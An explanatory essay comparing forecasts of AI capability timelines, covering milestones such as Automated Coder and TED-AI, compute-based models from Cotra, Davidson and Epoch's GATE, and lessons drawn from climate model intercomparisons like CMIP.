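# Comparing forecasts of AI capability and timelines from different forecasting models

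## What an AI forecast contains and when two can be compared

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as being able to write all the software at an AI company or do any desk job. Research groups, academic survey teams, prediction websites and AI companies publish these forecasts. The dates range from 2027 to well past 2050, and governments and investors plan around them.

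The dates of two forecasts are not enough to show whether the forecasts agree. Forecasters can name the same year for incompatible reasons, or name years fifteen apart without disagreeing. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of the field from the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues imagine a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right, because the researcher is dating a capability and the economist is dating its effect on the economy.

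### The parts of a forecast

A milestone is the event or ability that a forecaster puts a date on. A forecasting model is an explicit calculation that produces the date. Its inputs are the numbers that go in, such as how fast computing power grows each year or how much computing power the milestone requires. Its structure is the set of equations that turn those numbers into a date. Many forecasts are judgmental, meaning that a person or panel gives a year or a probability without publishing a calculation, so readers can't see whatever inputs and structure the forecaster used.

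Most forecasts also depend on conditions, which forecasters often leave unstated. A forecast that holds only if a stated condition comes true is a conditional forecast. Sarma and colleagues state that their analysis largely assumes the present course of investment and improvement will continue. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, published Thomas Kwa's research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Kwa thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. Without those two exceptions, his claim would be much stronger.

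A forecast also has a spread, which can't be worked out from the median alone. The median is the figure people usually quote, and it is the year by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. Eli Lifland gave a full spread for the automation of coding in the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. His median was mid-2032. He gave a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027, five years before the median, and a 10% chance of arrival after 2085, more than fifty years after it. Someone with the same median and a narrow spread would think such early or late arrival much less likely, a disagreement that matters for planning.

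Lifland's model gave late 2030, and he added about a year and a half to get his own median, mainly to allow for mistakes he might not have found and for a possible shortage of training data. One group's raw model output is therefore not directly comparable with another group's adjusted opinion, and the AI dates in published tables are not always labeled as one or the other.

### Milestones

The loosest milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI). Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields, which is one of eight definitions they list. Another milestone is transformative AI, which changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often take this to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Such effects can come long after the capability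 itself. American factories took two to four decades to show the productivity gains from electricity, though that lag may be a poor guide to AI, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products, and when society starts to change measurably.

Surveys of AI researchers tend to ask about high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, but its definition can vary even within one document. Sarma and colleagues define it in one place as machines outperforming humans at every task, and in another as machines that carry out most professions as well as a typical human does, which is a much lower bar. Language models drafted most of the report's text and the researchers checked it, which may explain the inconsistency. Wording also affects the answers. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and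 colleagues, the median year was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every possible task and 2116 for all occupations becoming fully automatable. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation also needs economic deployment. But "automatable", the wording that the AI Futures Project reports, means only that machines could do the work. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so much of the 69-year gap seems to come from how the question was framed.

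The AI Futures Project has more or less given up the term AGI and uses narrower milestones. Three of them recur in the later sections:

- An Automated Coder (AC) can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project. At that point the company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can take over AI research entirely, including the choice of which experiments to run, and leaves human researchers with nothing to add.
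- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human specialists in virtually every kind of mental work, and so could automate all white-collar jobs.

These are more precise than "AGI", but still somewhat vague. A reader of the AI Futures Project's forecasts complained that the TED-AI milestone is useless without a definition of "virtually", because the last 1% of tasks could be the hardest. The milestone is still useful, but the missing definition is a real problem. Kwa avoids this problem in his own model, whose equations never reach 100%, by forecasting when AI will have automated 99% of AI research and development.

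### Measures

Forecasters also need a quantity to extrapolate. One is effective compute, which is the computation used to train a system multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A method that gets the same result from half the computation doubles effective compute. Kwa writes it as C × S, where C is compute and S is software efficiency. In his model, C grows 2.6-fold a year in the near term and S grows 5-fold a year at the start of 2026, so effective compute grows about 13-fold a year.

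A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes, not how long the AI takes. METR introduced the measure in 2025 and first estimated its doubling time at about seven months. Several other forecasts have since used the doubling time as an input. A system's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so a forecast has to specify which one it uses.

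The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is a single score for each AI model, combined from many benchmarks. (A benchmark is a standard set of test questions.) Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, α describes how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. When C equals D the model gets half marks. Ho and colleagues fitted this to 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and so could compare systems that had never sat the same test. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so only differences between scores mean anything. And one number per model is a simplification,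 as they concede: Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and worse on one that involves images. Anthropic computes a version of the index for itself, the AECI.

A forecast on one measure can be converted into a forecast on another, up to a point. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly closely, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. But because the conversion is exponential, small errors in the score become large errors in the time horizon. When they extended their trend to October 2028, growth rates of 0.45 to 0.67 points a year gave time horizons of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

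The last measure is uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a kind of work. If AI does half the tasks in a project almost instantly and humans do the rest at the old pace, the project runs twice as fast. In general, the uplift is 1/(1 − f), where f is the share that AI has automated. Kwa put f between 0.25 and 0.5 for AI research in January 2026, which means an uplift between 1.33 and 2.

### Families of method, and what they lack

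Some forecasts estimate how much computation a milestone needs and when somebody will be able to supply it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report based the requirement on estimates of the computation in human brains and in evolution, and arrived at a median of about 2050. The requirement is the weak point because estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and nobody has shown that matching it produces general intelligence.

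Trend extrapolation extends a line without considering requirements. The simplest example that the AI Futures Project considers is revenue. Leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion at the end of 2025, growing 4.1-fold a year, and at that pace they would take in $100 trillion a year by the end of 2031. This projection is not credible at face value, because growth in every earlier technology industry has levelled off. Extrapolations of time horizons and ECI scores use the same reasoning and are equally vulnerable to a break in the trend.

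Models of automated AI research add a feedback loop. As AI does more of the work of improving AI, progress speeds up, which brings further automation sooner. Examples are Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, the AI Futures Model and Kwa's model. The dates they forecast depend heavily on how fast automation spreads through research tasks, and there are almost no good measurements of this.

The remaining families rely on human judgment. Expert surveys collect the opinions of people who know the technology but have no track record of predicting when AGI will arrive. The median for HLMI fell abruptly, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus pool the estimates of many users, and the Metaculus median for AGI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A platform needs questions that can be settled, so it has to define AGI by a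 few concrete tests. Sarma and colleagues think this narrower target probably makes platform dates earlier than survey dates.

They also note that surveys, platforms and compute models have all moved towards earlier dates, and they count this agreement as stronger evidence because they regard the methods as independent. But they warn in the same report that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, and that the apparent convergence may come from shared blind spots. The warning is better supported than the claim of independence. Kwa describes his inputs as educated guesses "from other AI timelines models and asking around". Davidson's model and GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, determine the training requirement in the same way as Cotra did. Agreement between such models therefore comes partly from a common source.

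The field's most basic problem is that nobody can score forecasters on AGI, because it has not arrived. An analysis of 95 old predictions found that those of experts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. The benchmarks that forecasters extrapolate soon leave little room to measure further progress. GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, a test of expert knowledge, in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86% three years later. Few models connect capability to economic effects. Small teams build the influential models, and outsiders have not systematically reproduced the results, looked for coding errors or tried other assumptions. Such checks matter, since the AI Futures Project later found a bug in its own *AI 2027* model that had exaggerated how much early AI coding tools would speed up research.

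Sarma and colleagues want independent replication, rival models with different structures, standard wording for questions, and forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. They also want a common record of the assumptions in each leading model. The common record would help most in comparing forecasts.

### One date, two disagreements

Suppose two models forecast the same milestone. Model A needs effective compute to grow 1,000-fold from today's level, and assumes that it grows 4-fold a year. Model B needs a 100,000-fold gain and assumes growth of 10-fold a year. With steady growth the waiting time is

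T = log R / log g,

where R is the gain that the milestone needs and g is the yearly growth factor. Model A gives log 1,000 / log 4, or 5.0 years. Model B gives log 100,000 / log 10, which is also 5.0 years. On a chart of forecasts they would sit on the same spot and seem to confirm each other.

Now give both models the same growth rate.

| Years to the milestone | Own growth rate | 4-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 4-fold for three years, then 2-fold |
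|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (needs 1,000-fold) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Model B (needs 100,000-fold) | 5.0 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 13.6 |

If growth is 4-fold a year, Model B's forecast lengthens to 8.3 years. The two models' dates had matched only because an opposite disagreement about growth cancelled a hundredfold disagreement about the requirement. When both models use the same growth rate, the disagreement about the requirement separates their dates by two years if growth is fast and by more than six if it slows after the third year.

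The models so far differ only in their inputs, but models can also differ in structure. Suppose Model C uses Model A's requirement and growth rate, but assumes that AI starts to help with research halfway to the goal (on a logarithmic scale) and doubles the pace from there. The first half takes 2.5 years at 4-fold a year and the second half 1.25 years at 16-fold, so Model C reaches the milestone in about 3.7 years. Swapping inputs between A and C would not bring their forecasts together, because they already share both inputs and differ only in the equation for progress.

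A and B may also have been forecasting different milestones. If an Automated Coder requires a 1,000-fold increase and TED-AI requires a 100,000-fold increase, the two requirements are compatible, and the 3.3 years between them in the second column are the time from one milestone to the next. A and B then disagree only about growth.

Kwa derived METR's simpler model from the AI Futures Model, cutting the parameters from 33 to 8. He left out time horizons and the separate treatment of research judgment. In his model, automation approaches 100% without reaching it, whereas in the AI Futures Model the curve levels off above 100%, so AI eventually does all the coding. His median for 99% automation was still 2032, near the AI Futures dates, and he concluded that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. The similar dates are some evidence for that, but weaker than they seem,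 partly because the two models share an important input: his figures for compute after 2030 approximate those of the AI Futures Model. His model also has no parameter for whether each doubling of the time horizon comes faster than the last. By his own account, that parameter can move the arrival of the Automated Coder in the larger model from 2028 to 2049, a range his model cannot reproduce.

The requirement is at least as uncertain in Kwa's model as in the toy example. In his model, the automated share of research rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve, and his range for the curve's steepness is wide. At the steep end of that range, going from half of all tasks to 99% requires about 1,000 times as much effective compute. At the shallow end, it requires more than 200 million times as much. If effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, the first increase would take less than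 three years and the second would take seven and a half.

### Four ways of comparing

The simplest way to compare forecasts is to put their published dates side by side. This shows the range of opinion and, if a group has asked the same question repeatedly, which way opinion is moving. It cannot show why two dates differ, or whether two dates that match, such as those from Models A and B, do so for the same reason.

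Swapping inputs means running one group's numbers through another group's model, as in the table. This separates disagreements about numbers from disagreements about equations, and it can show which number causes the gap. Davidson's model, for example, gave about 2040 with his original settings and gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on compute and algorithms. The method needs published models, which rules out most surveys and platforms. The inputs must also mean the same thing in both models, or the swap can produce a combination of numbers that nobody believes. Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague at the AI Futures Project, had this problem within a single model when he replaced an accelerating time-horizon trend with a steady one. He doubted whether he should hold his other inputs fixed, because the change altered what a given horizon length meant to him.

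A shared scenario instead gives every forecaster the same conditions. The organisers describe how AI develops, and forecasters answer as if the description were true. In the last column of the table, for example, growth slows after three years, and each model is used to forecast what follows. Judgmental forecasters can take part as easily as modellers because the exercise does not require equations. It isolates disagreement about the scenario's consequences. It does not show how likely the scenario is, and two people who expect very different futures may give identical answers within it. Forecasters will also fill gaps in the description differently, which will cause part of the remaining disagreement.

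The last method is to wait and score forecasts against what happened. Of the four methods, only this one can show that a forecaster was wrong. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023, and Sarma and colleagues summarise the results. AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range questions) both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd did best. By the second year the machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

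It is unknown whether skill at predicting next year's test scores carries over to predicting the date of AGI. One reason is that early results test only some components of a forecast. If effective compute grows 4-fold next year, Model A will have been right about growth and Model B wrong, but the result won't show whether the milestone needs a 1,000-fold or a 100,000-fold gain. Testing a model on past data has a similar limit. Kwa wanted to test his model on data from before 2026 but thought this was probably impossible, because AI had automated so little research before 2025 that the model's main effect would barely have shown up.

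## How climate researchers run shared scenarios through many models

Since about 1990, climate researchers have compared their models through model intercomparisons, in which separate teams run the same scenarios and report the same outputs. The largest is the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which began in the mid-1990s with a handful of models and is now in its seventh phase. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses CMIP results in its reports.

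### The procedure

Eyring, Bony and colleagues (2016), in *Overview of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project Phase 6 (CMIP6) experimental design*, set out the rules for the sixth phase. Every team first runs four baseline experiments:

- the atmosphere alone over recent decades, with the sea temperatures that people actually measured
- the whole climate under steady pre-industrial conditions
- an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide (CO2)
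- a rise in CO2 of 1% a year

A fifth required run simulates the period from 1850 to nearly the present. These runs show how each model behaves under simple conditions and are not forecasts. The four baseline experiments hardly change between phases, so researchers can compare a new model with one from ten years earlier.

The organisers also prescribe the inputs. For the historical run, all teams get the same data on greenhouse gases, land use, sunlight and volcanic eruptions. Eyring and colleagues concede that letting teams choose their own data might better show how uncertain the data are. They still strongly prefer common data, because otherwise nobody could tell whether two models' results differ because the models respond differently or only because their inputs differ. Teams examine uncertainty about the inputs in separate, additional runs.

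Researchers who model economies and energy use write scenarios of future emissions to 2100, and adjust them to continue smoothly from the historical record. Each climate team runs its model under these scenarios and reports temperature, rainfall and other results in a standard format. The files go into a public archive, where anyone can analyse them.

The results form a grid of models and scenarios, like the table for Models A and B in the previous section. Comparing the two models at the same growth rate shows how far their dates differ because of the models, and comparing one model's dates across growth rates shows the effect of the scenario. Climate teams also run the same model several times from slightly different starting points to allow for chance. Taylor (2012) lists among the aims of the fifth phase finding out why models with similar inputs give a range of responses, and answering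 that question requires a grid of this kind.

The separation is imperfect because each model calculates radiation in its own way, so the same amount of CO2 traps a different amount of heat in different models. Eyring and colleagues say that researchers did not measure these differences carefully in earlier phases, which made it harder to explain why the models disagreed.

A smaller intercomparison, *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026), compared eight climate models built with machine learning, from six groups. The teams could train them only on data from 1979 to 2014, and the organisers kept back the following decade as a test. The models reproduced the average climate well, typically better than a conventional model, according to *Introducing AIMIP* (Henn, 2026). But some of them badly underestimated the warming trend. When the organisers raised all sea temperatures by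 2 or 4 degrees, the predictions diverged and some looked physically implausible, so the models' agreement about the past was little guide to how they would behave outside it.

### Why agreement is weaker evidence than it looks

The usual argument for averaging many models is that their errors partly cancel. If the errors were independent, the average of 25 equally good models would have a fifth of the typical error of one model. Tebaldi and Knutti (2007), in *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections*, report that an equally weighted average usually matches the observed climate better than any single model does. But they argue that the benefit has a limit, because climate models have similar resolution, use the same theories and numerical methods, and sometimes borrow whole components from each other. Averaging more models does not cancel the errors that come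 from these shared features.

Tebaldi and Knutti also object to how the collection is assembled. The organisers ask for results from anyone willing to contribute, and whether a team takes part depends on its interest, funding and computers. They call the result an "ensemble of opportunity", which is neither a random nor a systematic sample of plausible models. The spread of its results could change in the next round even if nobody had learned anything new about the climate.

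The spread is also likely to be too narrow, because each team tries to build its best model and nobody has the job of building the most extreme model that still fits the data. Once a model matches observations, its developers rarely look for other settings that match equally well but give a different future. Tebaldi and Knutti's main example is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2. The large models of the time gave values from about 2.0 to 4.5 degrees. Studies using simpler models, or many variants of one model, found a substantial probability of values above 4.5, perhaps as high as 6 or more. Tebaldi and Knutti concluded that the range across models was probably a minimum. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) gave a similar warning but still weighted every model equally in its averages.

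A model can also fit the past for the wrong reasons. Many models reproduce the warming of the twentieth century, which depends on climate sensitivity, how much heat the oceans absorb and how strongly pollutants and gases act on the climate. An error in one of these can offset an error in another. Models A and B reached the same date in this way. A good fit is even weaker evidence if the developers adjusted the model to the same observations that they later use to judge it.

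Researchers have since worked out which models are related. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) took control runs, in which nothing external pushes the climate to change, and measured how temperature or rainfall varied across places and over time. They then used hierarchical clustering, which groups the most similar models first and then joins the groups into a tree. Models from the same institution were close together in the tree, as were successive versions of one model and models that shared an atmospheric component. In a sequel, Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) extended the analysis to the fifth phase. The newer models matched observations better than the older ones, but most had strong ties to their predecessors, and some shared code with other teams' models. They concluded that this interdependence makes the results harder to interpret and "largely goes unnoticed".

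Two models can produce similar output because they share ancestry or because both are right, so Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022) traced the code itself in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*. Few teams publish their code, so they reconstructed the descent of 167 models from papers, websites and project records. Kuma (2023), in a presentation with the same title, sorts these into 12 main families, whose members often have similar climate properties. Kuma and colleagues also cite an estimate, based on the similarity of model errors, that 24 models in the third phase were equivalent to about eight independent ones.

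### Hot models and weighting

The sixth phase included models with very high sensitivity, which Tebaldi and Knutti had noted were missing. In Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather says that about 20% of the models project 5 degrees or more of warming for a doubling of CO2. The new models represented ice, water and clouds in more detail. In the NASA summary *Climate simulations*, Palm (2022) quotes Hausfather and his co-authors as expecting models to converge as they become more realistic, though single improvements can change a model's sensitivity in the meantime.

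The IPCC responded in its sixth assessment by no longer treating every model's temperature projection as equally plausible. Lange (2022), in *Too Hot To Be True*, lists the evidence the IPCC used to judge them: past climates, measured surface temperatures, ocean heat, and models of individual physical processes. According to the magazine Reason, the adjustment lowered projected warming by 0.2 to 0.7 degrees across the emissions scenarios. Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022), in *Climate simulations*, urged other researchers to weight models by evidence too. However, Kuma and colleagues point out that other parts of the same assessment still use simple averages.

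Weighting by independence corrects a different problem, which is that a family of related models counts for more if it submits more versions. Suppose one family submits three versions of a model, each with a sensitivity of 5 degrees, and two other families submit one model each, with 3 degrees. Counting every model once gives an average of 4.2 degrees. Counting every family once gives 3.7, though the models are just as accurate as before. Kuma found that weighting by family or code narrows the gap between the average sensitivities of the fifth and sixth phases, so some of the apparent rise came from which families had contributed more models.

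Performance and independence can pull in opposite directions, and one early method shows what happens if agreement itself earns weight. Tebaldi and Knutti describe a formula that Giorgi and Mearns proposed in 2002, which in its simplest form is

weight = (ε / |B|) × (ε / |D|),

where B is the model's error on the present climate, D is the distance between its projection and the weighted average of all the projections, and ε is the size of natural variation, included so that small errors and distances do not count against a model. Doubling the distance from the consensus halves the weight. For winters in western North America late this century, under one emissions scenario, equal weights gave a 38% chance of warming by more than 4 degrees. This formula gave 11%. Critics objected that models may agree because they are related, in which case the second factor rewards them for sharing errors.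 By 2007 Giorgi was revising the method to remove it.

To weight models by performance, researchers have to choose what counts as performance. No model is best at everything, and Kuma and colleagues note that a model can describe today's climate accurately but get the change wrong. Performance weighting may also discard unusual but plausible models, making the spread look too narrow. Independence weighting can penalise a team that borrowed a component because it was the best one available. *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) argues that runs with very high sensitivity still have value as "what if" cases.

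Equal weighting is also a choice, and it is hard to defend because it gives the most weight to whichever family submits the most models. Tebaldi and Knutti argue that a model that has passed every comparison with observations is more likely to be right about the future than one that fails on basic features of the climate. Kuma and colleagues cite a comparison in which performance weighting improved the average but worsened the estimate of the spread, while weighting by dependence improved both. The "what if" argument is sound but doesn't require equal weights, since a planner can study a hot model as an unlikely and dangerous case without including it in the average.

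### Which of these conditions AI forecasting meets

An intercomparison first needs a set of shared scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has built one for AI, partly inspired by those used in climate research. Its team chose nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, which give 512 possible combinations of answers. They discarded the combinations they thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios. They also took part in an informal network whose members criticise each other's scenarios. However, most forecasting models can't use yes-or-no answers as inputs. The set also can't be used to estimate probabilities, because the team left out one combination, powerful open models without large-scale misuse, because it mattered less for policy, not because it was unlikely.

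Scenarios for forecasting models would have to prescribe values for some quantity, and the choice of quantity matters. In some CMIP runs the organisers prescribe the concentration of CO2, and in others they prescribe emissions and each model calculates the concentration. AI forecasters could similarly prescribe effective compute, or prescribe only hardware and leave each model to calculate the gain from better software. The first option would isolate disagreement about how much effective compute a milestone requires. The second would also include disagreement about how far AI speeds up its own improvement, so running both would separate the two sources of disagreement.

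AI forecasters mostly lack an agreed set of outputs, as the varying definitions of AGI and HLMI showed. This is probably the easiest problem to fix. Henn and colleagues set a short minimum list of outputs and made others optional, and at least one of the eight models still supplied only part of the minimum. AI forecasters could draw up a similar list, but they would also have to accept incomplete results from some models. Kwa's model, for instance, does not produce time horizons.

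Physical constraints are the hardest part of climate modeling to replace in AI forecasting. Climate models start from physical laws, which rule out many futures. Even so, most of the spread in their estimates of climate sensitivity comes from clouds, whose small-scale processes the models can only approximate. AI forecasting models consist almost entirely of such approximations. Chip production and electricity limit the hardware, but no known law determines how much research a given amount of effective compute can automate.

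AI forecasters have little past data that bears on the milestones. Climate teams can test against measurements going back to 1850, although Tebaldi and Knutti point out that they can never fully verify a projection for 2100, because actual emissions are very unlikely to follow any scenario exactly. AI forecasters have a few years of benchmark scores and time horizons, and hardly any record of automated research. Computing power, spending and software efficiency have all risen over those same years, so models that credit progress to different causes may fit the data about equally well. Henn and colleagues barred their participants from using CO2 as an input for a related reason. It rises so steadily that a learning system can use it as a clock and memorise when past events happened. Some AI forecasts are for close dates, however, and forecasters will be able to check one for 2028 much sooner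 than climate researchers can check one for 2100.

AI forecasting may be ahead of climate science in publishing code, at least where there is a model to publish. Kwa could simplify the AI Futures Model because its builders had described it openly, and a model as small as his is easy for outsiders to rerun. Small models are also easy to copy, and several AI forecasting models are derived from one another. Surveys and prediction platforms have no code, so they could join a shared-scenario comparison only by giving forecasts conditional on the same scenarios. A public archive like CMIP's would need each team's full spread of dates for every scenario, not just the median for the future the team thinks most likely.

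## Models built on training compute, and what happens when their inputs are swapped

The longest-established AI forecasting models start from training compute. Ajeya Cotra made the first influential one, biological anchors, in 2020. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) and Epoch AI's GATE (2025) build on hers, and the AI Futures Model is a later successor. Because these models share many inputs, outsiders have been able to swap one group's numbers for another's.

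### Biological anchors as a calculation

Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI. Her unit was the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation by a computer. As Scott Alexander explains in *Biological Anchors*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, she first estimated how much computation a human brain does, then how much training a neural network of similar power would need, and then adjusted for improving algorithms. The date is the first year t in which

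A(t) × G(t) ≥ R.

R is the training compute that transformative AI would need with 2020 algorithms. A(t) is the compute that a leading project could buy in year t, which depends on its budget and the price of chips. G(t) is how many times more efficient algorithms are in year t than in 2020. The product of A(t) and G(t) is effective compute.

The anchors are alternative estimates of R. In a 2023 review of timeline forecasts, Epoch AI lists the computation in a brain over one human lifetime, the computation in the whole evolution of the brain, and the number of parameters in the brain or the genome. For the anchors based on size, Cotra also varied how much processing the network would have to do each time it ran. The estimates range from 10^24 FLOP, at the low end of the lifetime anchor, to 10^52 FLOP, at the high end of the evolution anchor. GPT-3, the most advanced system of 2020, took about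 10^23 FLOP, according to Alexander's later post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. If effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it takes two and a half years to increase tenfold and seventy years to grow from the lowest estimate to the highest. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and calculated a cumulative probability for every year, including 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

For G, Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who rebuilt six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 70% a year. Cotra cut the rate to about 30% a year because she expected slower progress towards transformative AI. Researchers had a clear target in image recognition, but they cannot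 optimise directly for a system that does not exist yet. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input, and that she expected many readers to change her estimate.

Accounts of Cotra's median differ slightly. Epoch gives 2052, Alexander's later post gives 2053, and the RAND survey by Sarma and colleagues gives about 2050. In Epoch's figures, the probability by 2050 is 47%, only three percentage points lower than by 2052. The rounder figure probably reflects how people remembered the result. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a discussion about Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra worked, one participant recalls a median of about 30 years.

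The date 2040 also circulates. It is Cotra's personal median from 2022 and reflects a real change in her forecast. She used the same model but a less demanding definition of "transformative", so part of the twelve-year difference comes from the change of milestone.

### What Davidson and GATE kept, and what they added

Davidson set the compute requirement in the same way as Cotra, and his central figure was 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. In Cotra's calculation, AI contributes nothing to research until it reaches the requirement, but Davidson let AI take over tasks gradually as effective compute grows. Under the definition in John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), AI can automate a task if organisations would profit from adapting their work to use it and could do so within a year. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned from it in 2020.

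The FLOP gap controls this process. It is the ratio of the effective compute at which AI can do every task to the amount at which it can do 20% of them. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a referee's comments on Davidson's work, calls it the most important parameter in the model. Davidson's central estimate was a 10,000-fold gap, preceded by a hundredfold increase that takes AI from 1% of tasks to 20%. If doing every task requires 10^36 FLOP, AI would do 1% of tasks at 10^30 FLOP and 20% at 10^32.

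While AI crosses the gap, it speeds up its own development by doing part of the research on chips and algorithms and by attracting more money as it becomes more useful. In the model, investment surges at "wake-up", Davidson's term for the point when AI can do 6% of all economic tasks and 20% of AI research. Alexander reports in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* that Davidson expected the crossing to take about three years, with clearly superhuman AI within a year after that.

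A smaller gap doesn't necessarily make full automation arrive earlier. If full automation still requires 10^36 FLOP and the gap shrinks to a hundredfold, AI can automate 20% of tasks only at 10^34 FLOP. It then starts helping with research later, which delays full automation even though progress from 20% to 100% of tasks is faster.

Alexander credits the research feedback with moving the median from Cotra's 2053 to 2043, while Crox gives Davidson's date as 2040. The dates probably differ because 2040 is the result when every input has its best-guess value, and 2043 is the median over many runs with varied inputs. The median can be later if the inputs have more room to be wrong in the direction of slower progress. The difference in milestones doesn't explain the gap. Crox's date is for full automation of the economy and Alexander's is for AGI, which should come first because in Davidson's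 model AI can do all AI research slightly before it can do every job.

*GATE* (2025), the paper in which Epoch describes its model, takes the FLOP gap from Davidson and credits Cotra as an inspiration for connecting compute to the tasks AI can do. The share of tasks that AI can automate is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log T + Δ) / Δ,

where C is the effective compute behind the most capable system, T is the amount at which AI can do everything, Δ is the FLOP gap in powers of ten, and f₀ is the share already automated at the start. The logarithms are to base 10. The formula applies between T/10^Δ and T; below that range the share stays at f₀, and above it the share is 100%. If T is 10^36 and Δ is 4, for example, a system with 10^34 can do half of the tasks that people still had to do at the start. T has the same role as Cotra's R, and it is no better known. Epoch lets users set it for themselves.

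GATE's main addition is that it models investment decisions. In Davidson's model, the user enters how fast spending grows before and after wake-up. In GATE, an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips and chip factories, research, and ordinary capital to maximize the value of consumption over time. The planner also divides computing power between training better systems and running existing ones. Automation raises output, and the extra output pays for more investment. Adjustment costs keep the planner from building everything at once.

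In the standard version, the planner knows exactly how much automation each investment will produce. Real investors don't, and according to the paper this uncertainty would probably reduce their spending, so Epoch offers an optional version in which the planner has to learn how much to expect. The standard version also lets displaced workers move freely to tasks that AI can't yet do, which by the paper's own account may make the economic effects come too fast. The results are therefore closer to what would be worth doing in an ideal economy than to a forecast of what companies will do.

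Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, spent about three hours reviewing the paper, and his notes appear in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*. He thought GATE was better than earlier models at showing how automation leads to revenue and then to new chip factories. But he couldn't see how it dealt with the hardest questions: how returns to software research fall near the limits, how AI gets better at research as it gets more training, and whether AI could speed up factory construction. He called the assumptions on these points "fatal" because they amounted to ignoring superhuman speed and quality.

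Much of that objection concerns the time after AI matches people, so it counts more against GATE's growth figures than against its date for full automation. The point about research also applies to the date. When Greenblatt ran the online version, even the 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median, and he couldn't tell which parameters caused the difference. He suspected that no settings would reproduce his view, which would mean the disagreement is about the model's structure. Running GATE with all of his numbers could have tested that.

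### Epoch's side-by-side comparison

Before it built GATE, Epoch compared ten forecasts of transformative AI or AGI in its 2023 review, five from models and five judgmental. Each staff member weighted the model-based forecasts by how likely the model's assumptions were to be essentially right, and the judgmental forecasts by how likely the forecaster was to be well calibrated on this question.

| Forecast | Chance by 2050 | Median | Average staff weight |
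|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | |
| Biological anchors | 47% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 11% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | 8% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights-based model | 8% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 25% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| Weighted average of models | 27% | 2089 | |
| **Judgmental forecasts** | | | |
| Samotsvety (forecasting team) | 60% | 2043 | 0.40 |
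| Metaculus | 63% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Ajeya Cotra, 2022 | 60% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 44% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 40% | 2059 | 0.08 |
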